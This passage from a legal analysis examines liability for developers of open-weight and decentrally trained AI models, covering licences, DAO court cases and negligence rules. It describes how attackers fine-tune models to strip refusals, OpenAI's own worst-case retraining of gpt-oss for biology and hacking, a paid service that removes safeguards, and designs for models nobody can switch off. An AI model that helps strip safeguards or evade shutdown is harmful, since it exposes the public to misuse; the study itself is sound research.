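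As with the gun kits, the less work the product leaves to the fine-tuner, the less the fine-tuner's choice excuses the developer. Someone who wanted sexual images from version 2.0 had to supply sexual pictures and train the model on them. With version 1.5, the fine-tuner only needed to add a face, and sexual images of invented children might need no fine-tuner.

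## How open-weight language models are released and what a release shows about intent

A developer that publishes a language model's weights gives up the same control that Stability AI gave up over Stable Diffusion. The developer still chooses the licence, the forbidden uses, the tests it runs before release and the words it uses to attract users. These public choices are often plaintiffs' first evidence of what the company intended, because plaintiffs rarely see its private memos until a case is well advanced.

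### What developers publish with the weights

OpenAI released two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell them. It added a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a determined attacker could train the models to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. It also says that the companies building on the models will "make and implement their own decisions" about safety.

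Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, a model for programming and other multi-step office work that it released on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that businesses may alter the model and sell copies if they pass the licence on with each one. The licence forbids fraud, attacks on other people's computer systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that European Union law classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants, so anyone who builds such a product does so at their own risk. By the day after the release, people had posted versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards bypassed, and anyone who uses one of these breaks the licence.

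Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework commits the company to testing its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, using automated benchmarks and experts who try to make the models misbehave. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to an earlier hosted model, Nova Premier, to check whether it could help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or automated AI research. An open-weight model needs a harder test because people outside the company can retrain it. Amazon (2026) promoted Ergo's coding scores, speed and price when announcing the model, and said customers wanted open weights because they "put them in control of their AI".

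The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October 2026. Its licence, adapted from the permissive MIT licence, is free for anyone who does not sell model hosting (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Mistral reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model in the company's tests. Mistral also advertises that Large 4 does legitimate security work "without unnecessary refusals". That work includes finding and reproducing software flaws, which attackers also have to do.

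Among the three Chinese models in the same test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94% of the requests, GLM-5.3 refused 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. Mistral ran the test and competes with all three developers, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. DeepSeek's low score is also poor evidence that it wanted hackers as users, since it may have spent less on this kind of training. Some Chinese developers have not tried to restrict misuse by licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the ordinary MIT licence, which bans no uses. Moonshot modified that licence for Kimi K2 the same year, mainly adding a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name.

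Developers seem most likely to enforce the terms that protect their revenue. Under Ergo's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates have total revenue of $20 million a year. Amazon could easily find and sue such a company, whereas the ban on fraud applies mainly to people it knows only by username. Cornelißen also notes that the licence names no governing law and no court for disputes, which would be odd if Amazon expected to sue many users.

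Ergo's size gives companies that rent out servers some of the control that Amazon gave up. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the latest data-centre chips, whereas gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Someone who wants to misuse Ergo will therefore usually have to rent servers, and the rental company can close the account, though it may not know what the customer is doing. Amazon also offers Ergo as a hosted model and says that the service does not store customers' data. This suits businesses with confidential documents, but it also means Amazon knows less about misuse.

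### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That measure is a poor guide to how a model behaves after an attacker has retrained it. Mistral's 96.6% figure has the same limitation.

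The OpenAI researchers imagined a skilled team that had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time and could gather its own training data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost none and kept its general abilities. Next they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it had access to the web, and in hacking, where it practiced on puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

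OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, its hosted model, that did not refuse requests. It had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down, but did worse on the company's other biology tests. It also fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was also weaker than o3 at hacking.

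OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open models already scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is a serious test. The researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, a flaw that works against OpenAI. But they tested only two fields, so the results don't measure risks such as fraud, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the real danger. People will also still have the weights after 2025 and can apply newer methods to them.

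Later developers can't rely on the result either. OpenAI could be reassured that gpt-oss had not overtaken a hosted model it considered safe enough. Sixteen months later, Amazon reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on a set of Amazon's own software tasks, against 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a hosted model from the previous generation. These scores don't directly measure biological capability, but they show how quickly a comparison of this kind goes out of date.

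### Does the test show knowledge or care?

OpenAI knew that people could remove its open-weight model's refusals almost completely, because its own staff had done it. Under Thompson's moral test, it could not plead ignorance if somebody later did the same. This knowledge would count for much less in an American court, because it concerns what some unidentified person might do, and *Cox* and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* both require more than that.

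OpenAI also learned little from the test beyond an estimate of how bad the result of removing refusals would be. Researchers had been publishing ways to remove refusals for years, and a developer that skipped the test could hardly claim to be unaware of them. A company that seeks such an estimate is doing the opposite of wilful blindness, as the Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech*. If courts treated the test as proof of guilty knowledge, lawyers would have good reason to advise developers never to run one.

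The test is stronger evidence of care if a bad result would have stopped the release. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it would have, because the result was good. The evidence is also stronger because OpenAI had defined the High threshold beforehand, so it could not adjust the threshold to fit the result. At the time, OpenAI was treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and it kept that product on its own servers.

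OpenAI's second argument, that comparable open models already existed, is less convincing. It resembles an excuse Thompson rejects, that another laboratory would have published a model anyway. OpenAI's version is stronger because people could already download the other models. But if every developer compares its release only with the most recent one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept.

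OpenAI's model card also has an appendix listing which outside recommendations the company adopted and which it did not. A plaintiff's lawyer would surely be most interested in the ones it did not adopt. But most companies keep such lists private, so publishing one is some evidence of good faith.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Training a model to refuse teaches it to withhold dangerous knowledge it has. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the model's training text. In an experiment reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text about biological threats and then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

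Like OpenAI, they then took the role of an attacker. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times better than earlier safeguards added after the main training. The researchers saw no loss in the models' other abilities. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine.

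OpenAI's results were more discouraging. It filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains.

The two findings are probably compatible. A model trained on half of a large biology collection still has plenty to learn from, while the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained without most of what they would need on one narrow subject. OpenAI's benchmarks also tested broad laboratory skills that a medical researcher would want a model to have, and OpenAI let its retrained model browse the web, where filtering helps least. The *Deep Ignorance* models were much smaller than Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it remains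 uncertain how much the method would cost and how well it would work at that size.

Filtering suits knowledge that few honest users need. It is much less useful against hacking, because Mistral is selling the skill of finding software flaws. It would do almost nothing about fraud. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email, written to trick someone into giving up a password, that looks identical to a harmless one. No filter could remove the ability to write the phishing email and leave the ability to write the harmless one.

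A developer that filters its training data has put resources into a safeguard that keeps working after the developer loses control of the model, which is good evidence that it did not want the misuse. Leaving the data unfiltered is only weak evidence that it did, because the method is new and covers few kinds of harm.

### Licences that nobody enforces

Almost every licence for a prominent American or European model forbids some kinds of misuse, and companies cite these bans when governments ask about safety. Meta cited its own in 2024, when the US government asked about the risks of open models. Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think policymakers should be much more sceptical of such bans.

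A software licence normally works through copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them infringes the copyright. But model weights are numbers that a machine produced, and a court might well find them purely functional and therefore not covered by copyright. The developer would then have no copyright to license.

The developer could still argue that the user had agreed to a contract. Some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy, because they hold that federal law overrides it. A contract also binds only the people who made it. In the fake nude hypothetical, the man got the model from an app, which got it from a stranger, and he may never have seen the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley found that federal laws on computer intrusion and digital locks offer developers little help.

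As of 2024, developers had reportedly suspended some accounts over breaches of their terms, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Stable Diffusion offered good test cases, since its licence banned harassment and many people were plainly breaking it. In August 2024, the San Francisco city attorney sued the owners of some "nudify" websites, but the developers did not.

xAI did sue a user over its terms in July 2026, but it could do so only because it ran a hosted service and had a contract with him. A win would tell a developer of open weights very little about whether it could enforce a licence against a stranger who had downloaded a file.

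Henderson and Lemley see some good in unenforceable terms, because broad bans can stop honest researchers from studying a model. Read literally, Ergo's ban on getting around safeguards would forbid an outsider from running the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI are unlawful, instead of leaving that to each company's lawyers.

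By one account, California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to bind their licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to put a hidden label on its output. If a company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence for an open-weight model would change what the licensee may lawfully do, but the licensee would still have the weights.

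A ban on misuse shows very little about intent. A company that secretly hoped to attract swindlers would ban fraud too, because it would lose nothing by adding the clause and its lawyers would insist on it. Cox's warnings and suspensions were better evidence, since they at least risked annoying paying customers. A developer of open weights has a few comparable options. For instance, Amazon could ask Hugging Face to take down the altered copies of Ergo without first winning a lawsuit. If Amazon knew about the copies and never asked, it would seem less serious about the ban.

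### Who removes the safeguards, and why

People who remove a model's safeguards often call the result "uncensored." Wallace and colleagues write that many open models have an uncensored version. In one of their examples, the search company Perplexity altered DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Other people want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss drug doses without a lecture, and some want help with a crime. A count of models labeled "uncensored" would lump these different purposes together.

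*AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that began selling access to open models without safeguards that September. Independent testers used its service to remove the safeguards from major models in less than ten minutes, and the altered models then gave instructions for dangerous activities. The company offers the service for testing computer security and generating training data, both real uses.

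That description of its customers is also the new company's defence, and it resembles the one Taylor Huddleston gave for NanoCore. Whether the company is closer to NanoCore or to Metasploit depends on who pays it $20 a month. The company could find out who these customers are because, unlike someone who posts a file anonymously, it has a name, a bank account and its own servers.

The developers can also pass on responsibility. Amazon can say that anyone using an altered Ergo is breaking its licence, and OpenAI can say that it warned everyone this might happen. Both statements are true and would remain so even if the developers did nothing more.

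A victim could argue that an uncensored model is tailored to unlawful use. This would probably fail, because the altered model can still do nearly everything the original could, from translating letters to fixing code. The argument would be stronger if the court judged the alteration separately, as Judge Tigar did with NVIDIA's scripts, but it might still fail because security testers and novelists have lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse. The victim would then have to try to prove whom the seller wanted as customers.

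### Three invented releases

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, publish equally capable language models. In each case a gang retrains the model and uses it to cheat pensioners out of their savings. The rule in *Grokster* belongs to copyright law, so the pensioners would probably sue for aiding and abetting fraud. But they would still have to show what each company intended, and they could reasonably start with the three kinds of evidence in *Grokster*: which users the company sought, whether it tried to prevent misuse, and how it made money.

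Alder describes its model as a general assistant, publishes the results of a worst-case test and bans fraud in its licence. It has not sought out any particular group of users, and it earns nothing when a gang downloads a free file. Its test shows that it foresaw misuse by someone, but that is not enough to prove intent. Alder would easily defeat an inducement claim, and probably would even without the test and the ban, because under *Grokster* missing safeguards cannot prove intent on their own.

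Birch advertises its model with the slogan "No refusals, no limits". This is a harder case, but the slogan alone probably would not make Birch liable. Many law-abiding people dislike refusals, and Mistral appeals to some of them by promising fewer unnecessary ones. Birch's position would be worse if it ran the advertisement on a forum for swindlers, or if its demonstration video showed the model writing a scam message to a lonely widower. That would resemble Huddleston's advertising on HackForums, or MiniMax's alleged use of Spider-Man pictures in its advertising. Even an unpublished draft of such a video could count as evidence of intent, as StreamCast's draft advertisements did.

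Cedar's first model refused to write scam letters, and downloads were poor. Its second has no safeguards because, according to an email, the company dropped them to win users back. The teenagers suing Stability AI allege much the same about its image filter. The Cedar email proves that the company knew how to make a safer model and chose not to. It also proves that Cedar acted, rather than just failing to act. The court found no such act in Mexico's case against the gun makers.

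Even so, it would be strange to treat Cedar more harshly than a company that never had safeguards. That would discourage developers from adding safeguards they might later want to loosen, and some do need loosening, as Stability AI's strict filter did. In a negligence or product liability case, the safer first model would be powerful evidence, but proving that Cedar wanted the fraud requires more.

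We don't know who the lost users were. If Cedar's staff found that they were mostly novelists and customer service firms, dropping the safeguards was a commercial decision with foreseeable harm to other people. If the staff found that they were mostly swindlers and the company set out to get them back, Cedar's conduct was very close to that of StreamCast, which built its business plan around Napster's users. Cedar's records might show who they were if it had hosted its first model. Because it published the weights, it may never have known, and the pensioners would have to rely on any guesses its employees wrote down.

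## Training runs and organisations with no single operator

Alder, Birch and Cedar each published a model under its own name, so the cheated pensioners at least knew whom to sue. Several AI developers now train models on computers that belong to dozens or thousands of other people, and some want the finished model to have no owner who could switch it off. People defrauded with such a model might find only a list of usernames, with no company to sue.

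### How separate sites train one model

To train a language model, a developer shows it text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this step many thousands of times. In a data centre, the chips pool their adjustments after every step over fast connections. Internet links can be a thousand times slower, so chips on different continents would be idle nearly all the time if they did the same.

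Decentralised training makes these exchanges rarer and smaller. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how the startup Prime Intellect did it in the autumn of 2024:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the whole model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for 100 steps on its own share of the text, which takes about 38 minutes.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the round began.
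4. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the copy they all started from, and begin the next round with identical copies.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

new shared weights = old shared weights + average of the sites' changes

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights. At the usual four bytes each, a site would have to send about 40 gigabytes after every step. Sending updates once every 100 steps cuts the average to 0.4 gigabytes a step. Prime Intellect also rounded the change in each weight to 8 bits instead of 32, which brought the average down to 0.1 gigabytes, a 400-fold reduction in total.

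Later projects cut the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose sites exchanged changes every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096. Each change sent took 14 bits, 12 for its position and 2 for its value, so one exchange was about 146 times smaller than a full one. Each site recorded what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes.

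Copies that train alone drift apart, which makes the method less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continues, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a central one to reach the same quality.

### The runs so far

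Large companies also train single models across several data centres, but one company still operates all of them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "distributed" training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. They wrote in July 2025 that no training system had yet become fully decentralised, and none of the runs below clearly meets their definition.

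Thirty contributors supplied computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1. The model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. A slightly larger model that Meta trained centrally on the same amount of text and released in early 2023 scored 46.9%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a far smaller model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing power to train.

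Prime Intellect built its next model, the 32-billion-parameter *INTELLECT-2* (2025), from an existing model, QwQ-32B. The company trained it further to reason through trial and error, with more than 800 machines generating the trial answers. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to have done worse than QwQ-32B, though decentralisation may not be the reason. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

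Nous Research, another startup, built a network called Psyche and used it to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion word fragments. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had seen 1.2 trillion and scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous then moved on to other models. It later trained two versions of its chat model Hermes 4.3, one on Psyche and one centrally, and says the Psyche version did better on a set of tests.

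Covenant-72B is the strongest result. The startup Covenant AI trained it with more than 70 contributors on Templar, its network on the Bittensor blockchain. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. But it did worse than LLaMA-2 on some other tests, and LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, more than two years earlier. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so they were not hobbyists.

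Pluralis Research's runs come closer to the picture of volunteers training a model at home. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports that the company's first open run used more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips and produced a 7.5-billion-parameter model. According to the company's *What is Agora?*, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model in May 2026 and tested its upgraded system on a 13-billion-parameter one that September. But at one point during the May run, its public dashboard showed that the company itself was operating 92% of the computing power.

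All these runs are small. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the biggest models. The computing power used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for the biggest centralised runs, so decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

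### Who made the decisions

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the data | Prime Intellect and partners | Nous | Covenant AI and partners | Pluralis |
| Built the training system | Prime Intellect | Nous | Covenant AI, on Bittensor | Pluralis |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Approved contributors | Anyone with the chips, if an automated check accepted their work | Anyone, through an online queue |
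| Published the weights | Prime Intellect | Psyche Foundation, whose Hugging Face page lists its members | Covenant AI and partners | Design splits them between devices |

Each run had an organiser that a victim could name. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that a program on the Solana blockchain coordinates its runs with "no human intermediary". The program keeps the list of participants and helps assign the data, but it carries out decisions that Nous has already made. The same announcement explains which models Nous has decided to train and which datasets it is mixing.

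Covenant AI's run was the most open, but people steered it too. Lidin and colleagues extended the schedule when fewer contributors joined than they had hoped, and changed a setting to restart progress when it stalled. They also did the final round of fine-tuning outside the network. The contributors supplied chips and electricity but had little or no say over the model.

A dispute soon raised the question of who controlled Bittensor, the underlying blockchain. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project* (2026) reports that three people managed the digital keys that approve updates to Bittensor. Dare alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves alone held the real power. Unchained's *Covenant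 AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports that he also accused Steeves of stopping the token payments Covenant AI depended on and selling large amounts of the token to pressure the company.

Dare had lost his income and was not a neutral source. But if he is right, one person could cut off a project's money, which a plaintiff's lawyer would want to know. People who quietly share power while a project is going well have a strong reason to say who holds it once they fall out.

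### Reasons for having no centre

Most of the reasons these companies give are ordinary, such as using idle chips and avoiding the cost of a data centre. Kryś and colleagues add that people might allow training on their private records, such as conversations or data from their cars, if the records never had to leave their own machines.

The companies also want to resist control. Jaghouar and colleagues write that central training creates "significant points of control" and raises the risk that somebody will capture or misuse the technology. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research describes Psyche as "censorship-resistant" and promises models that no single entity controls. Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, fears that a few corporations will own the technology that replaces office work.

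None of these statements mentions escaping lawsuits. A network that resists censorship by a government or a rival would also resist a court order, and its designers presumably know that. But someone can want a model to be hard to suppress without wanting anyone to commit fraud with it, and the statements show nothing about misuse. Nous's advertising is slightly more relevant. Nous says that Hermes 4.3 beat every popular model on RefusalBench, a test that rewards a model for helping instead of refusing. Like Birch's slogan, this claim would attract many honest users as well as some crooks.

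Developers could also use the same techniques to avoid regulation. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide a run between several cloud companies so that each saw only a small job, and that sites that communicate once every 38 minutes would be harder to spot. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try this. A developer who did would plainly have the purpose of avoiding the law, since splitting a run this way slows training and has little other use.

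### A model that nobody holds

In the INTELLECT and Covenant runs, every site held the complete model and could have kept it. Pluralis wants to prevent that, so its software splits the model into consecutive stages. Each device holds one stage and passes its results to a device holding the next. Several devices hold copies of each stage in case one drops out.

A patient participant might still collect the model's stages one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes to prevent this by continually changing the stages, so that the current ones work together but ones copied at different times do not. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) counts a design as successful only if stealing the model would take more computing power than training it again.

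The reason is that if anyone could take the weights, they could offer the model more cheaply from a data centre, and the people who trained it would earn nothing. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) proposes that contributors own shares of the model and collect fees from its users.

Long says the main danger is that nobody can halt such a model alone, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". He still argues that decentralisation lowers the overall risk, because outsiders can watch the training and more people share in governing it. Watching the training would help outsiders judge what the model can do, but they would learn nothing about someone who later uses it to commit fraud.

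A Pluralis model is in one respect easier to stop than an open-weight model. Published weights remain usable as long as anybody keeps a copy, but a Pluralis model cannot run without every stage. If a court could reach everyone who held copies of one stage, the whole model would stop working.

The plan to charge for access also weakens the participants' defence. Software that can block people who haven't paid could probably block known fraudsters too, and a group that profits from misuse it could prevent may be vicariously liable. In practice, the group could prevent misuse only if its participants could agree to change the rules.

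### Ooki DAO

The closest legal precedents come from cryptocurrency. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs software on a blockchain by voting with digital tokens instead of appointing directors.

From 2019, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, ran a trading platform on the Ethereum blockchain where customers could borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company did not register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator for such trading. It held keys that let it change the platform's code, pause trading or redirect funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO, whose members could do the same things by vote. The platform went on charging fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders believed the change would "insulate" the platform from regulators.

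Bean and Kistner settled with the CFTC for $250,000, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. In September 2022 the CFTC also sued Ooki DAO, but could not find anybody to accept the papers. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* explains that the CFTC posted the papers in the website's help chat and on the DAO's discussion forum instead. Judge William Orrick accepted this as proper notice.

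Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Anyone who did would have risked becoming its representative, and perhaps a defendant. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Judge Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without forming a company. Commodities law covers associations, so he could hold the DAO liable. He relied on the token holders' control over the keys. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also covered the companies that hosted the site or registered its address.

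Orrick did not need the founders' motive to find the DAO liable, because the duty to register applied regardless. He did consider their motive when assessing whether the violations would continue. The company had handed over its business "apparently for the express purpose of avoiding regulation", and he treated that as one reason to issue a permanent injunction.

The ruling has less authority than it seems to. Because nobody defended the case, Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's factual allegations were true, including the one about the founders' beliefs. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that a default judgment does little to bind later courts.

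### Lido DAO's investors

When people run a business together without forming a company, American law can treat them as a general partnership even if they never meant to form one, and each partner can be personally liable for what the business does. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* reports that in 2023 a judge in southern California allowed such a claim over Ooki's predecessor, bZx DAO, to proceed.

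Andrew Samuels made the same argument about Lido DAO, which runs a cryptocurrency service. He bought its tokens, sold them at a loss about a month later, and sued on the ground that nobody had registered them as securities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that the founders were abroad or impossible to find, so he also sued four investment firms that had put money into Lido.

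In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let the case proceed against Lido and some of the investors. In his ruling, quoted in Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, he described a DAO as a kind of organisation that "seems designed, at least in part, to avoid legal liability". According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), he relied chiefly on allegations that these investors had participated meaningfully in the organisation. He assumed those allegations were true, so he did not decide whether anyone was actually a partner.

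Paradigm, one of the firms Samuels sued, led a $50 million investment in Nous in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). As a shareholder, it would normally risk only the money it invested. If Nous dissolved itself into a DAO and Paradigm voted on how to run Psyche, Paradigm could face far larger claims, so an ordinary limited company gives better protection to an investor who can be found.

Contributors who only lend chips to a training run face less risk, because they have done less than Lido's investors allegedly did and less than the people who voted in Ooki. Long's contributors would face more risk because they would share the income, and American partnership law often presumes that people who share a business's profits are partners.

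### Liable or reachable

Every decentralised training run so far has had a responsible party. Prime Intellect, Nous, Covenant AI and Pluralis all have staff and investors, and they chose what to build. If they withdrew, the DAO cases suggest that a court could still treat the people who took over as an association or a partnership.

But those cases settle only whom a victim can sue. Ooki broke a law by running an unregistered exchange, whereas training a general-purpose model breaks no comparable law. The pensioners would still have to prove that somebody wanted the fraud or knowingly helped with it, which is harder with a loose group. If one Covenant contributor had recommended the model on a forum for swindlers, that would be good evidence against him but weak evidence against the other 70 or so, unless he spoke for the group.

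Being liable is different from being reachable. A person is liable if a court would hold them responsible, and reachable if somebody can find them, bring them to court and make them pay or stop. Prime Intellect is easy to reach, but on the public evidence it would probably not be liable for a stranger's fraud. Ooki DAO was liable, but the only people behind it whom the CFTC made pay were its two founders, who settled. Lido's investors were reachable, which is largely why Samuels sued them.

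When courts cannot reach the organisers, plaintiffs sue whoever has a known address and money, which gives contributors an incentive to be hard to trace and hold few assets. Jaghouar and colleagues thank some of INTELLECT-1's contributors only by pseudonyms such as "kiteman" and "toptickcrypto". These people probably had nothing to hide, but a careless contributor to a worse project could use a pseudonym to avoid being identified.

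Kryś and colleagues think that a fully peer-to-peer network could one day train or run a model with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise warns that regulators would have no single point of control to target. The organisers' visibility would then matter less, because they could lose in court and still be unable to obey an order to stop. Tornado Cash's developers were in that position because their pools were immutable.

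Today's projects still rely on companies that a court can find. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged all their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company. Psyche's participants post copies of the model to Hugging Face during training. An order like the one in the Ooki case, addressed to such companies, could interrupt a run even if nobody knew who the contributors were.

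Any intervention to stop the model would have to come early. While Covenant AI was still training it, closing the storage accounts would have halted the work. When training ended, every site that had stayed to the last round held the finished model, and the organisers then published it. A judge could still fine the organisers, but even all the contributors acting together could not now withdraw the model.

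## Liability rules that do not depend on intent

The law has the most influence over developers before they publish a model's weights. At that point, inducement liability gives a developer little reason to make the model safer, as long as nobody at the company promotes misuse. Other rules can make a supplier liable because it was careless, because it designed the product badly, or just because the product did harm. A victim who relies on one of these rules doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company intended.

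### Why purpose is hard to rely on

A company holds most of the evidence about its own purpose, so an intent test is more reliable at identifying companies that put their purpose in writing than companies that cause harm. StreamCast lost largely because its staff wrote down which users they hoped to attract, while Mexico lost its case against the gun makers before it could demand any documents from them.

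A large company may not have a single purpose. When it loosens a filter, the engineers may want better pictures of hands, the sales staff may want more subscribers, and perhaps nobody wants fake nudes. Intent is even harder to prove when AI agents act on their own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws against such agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

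A developer that is indifferent to misuse and has ten million users may also contribute to far more of it than a malicious developer with 300 customers. A woman depicted in a fake nude is no better off because the developer was indifferent rather than malicious.

### What an intent test protects

Developers know that someone will misuse any capable general-purpose model. If knowledge and harm were enough for liability, few companies could safely sell an image model or a remote administration tool. On the day of release, a developer can understand and obey a duty not to court wrongdoers. Under a duty to be reasonable, a jury decides years later which safeguards the developer should have used, and Justice Breyer's worry in *Grokster* about long trials over technical choices applies more strongly.

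The difference matters most to small developers and researchers. A graduate student can avoid advertising to swindlers without spending anything, but she cannot afford the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If the law required one, she might publish nothing, while the largest companies could easily pay for it.

In the United States, there is also a constitutional argument against such rules. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company can make a similar argument about a tool that produces pictures or text, though filtering a model's output is easier than reading every book in a shop.

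### One safeguard under four rules

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of an image model and expects people to use it to make fake nudes, causing $10 million of harm. The developer could filter sexual pictures out of the training data for $1 million. The filtered model would be worse at drawing people, a loss to honest users worth another $1 million. The filter would prevent only $3 million of the harm, because some abusers would retrain the model or use a different one. These numbers are invented, and a court would have great difficulty estimating the real ones.

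Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. American judges often explain it with a formula from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless when:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

For a safeguard that only reduces the harm, the right-hand side is the expected harm it avoids. Here the filter costs $2 million in total and avoids $3 million in expected harm, so leaving it out would be careless. If it degraded the model enough to cost honest users $2.5 million, the total cost would be $3.5 million and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

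A claim for defective design applies much the same calculation to the product instead of the developer's conduct. The victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one the maker could have adopted at acceptable cost. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 guide for judges moved design claims towards this weighing of risk and usefulness, and so closer to negligence.

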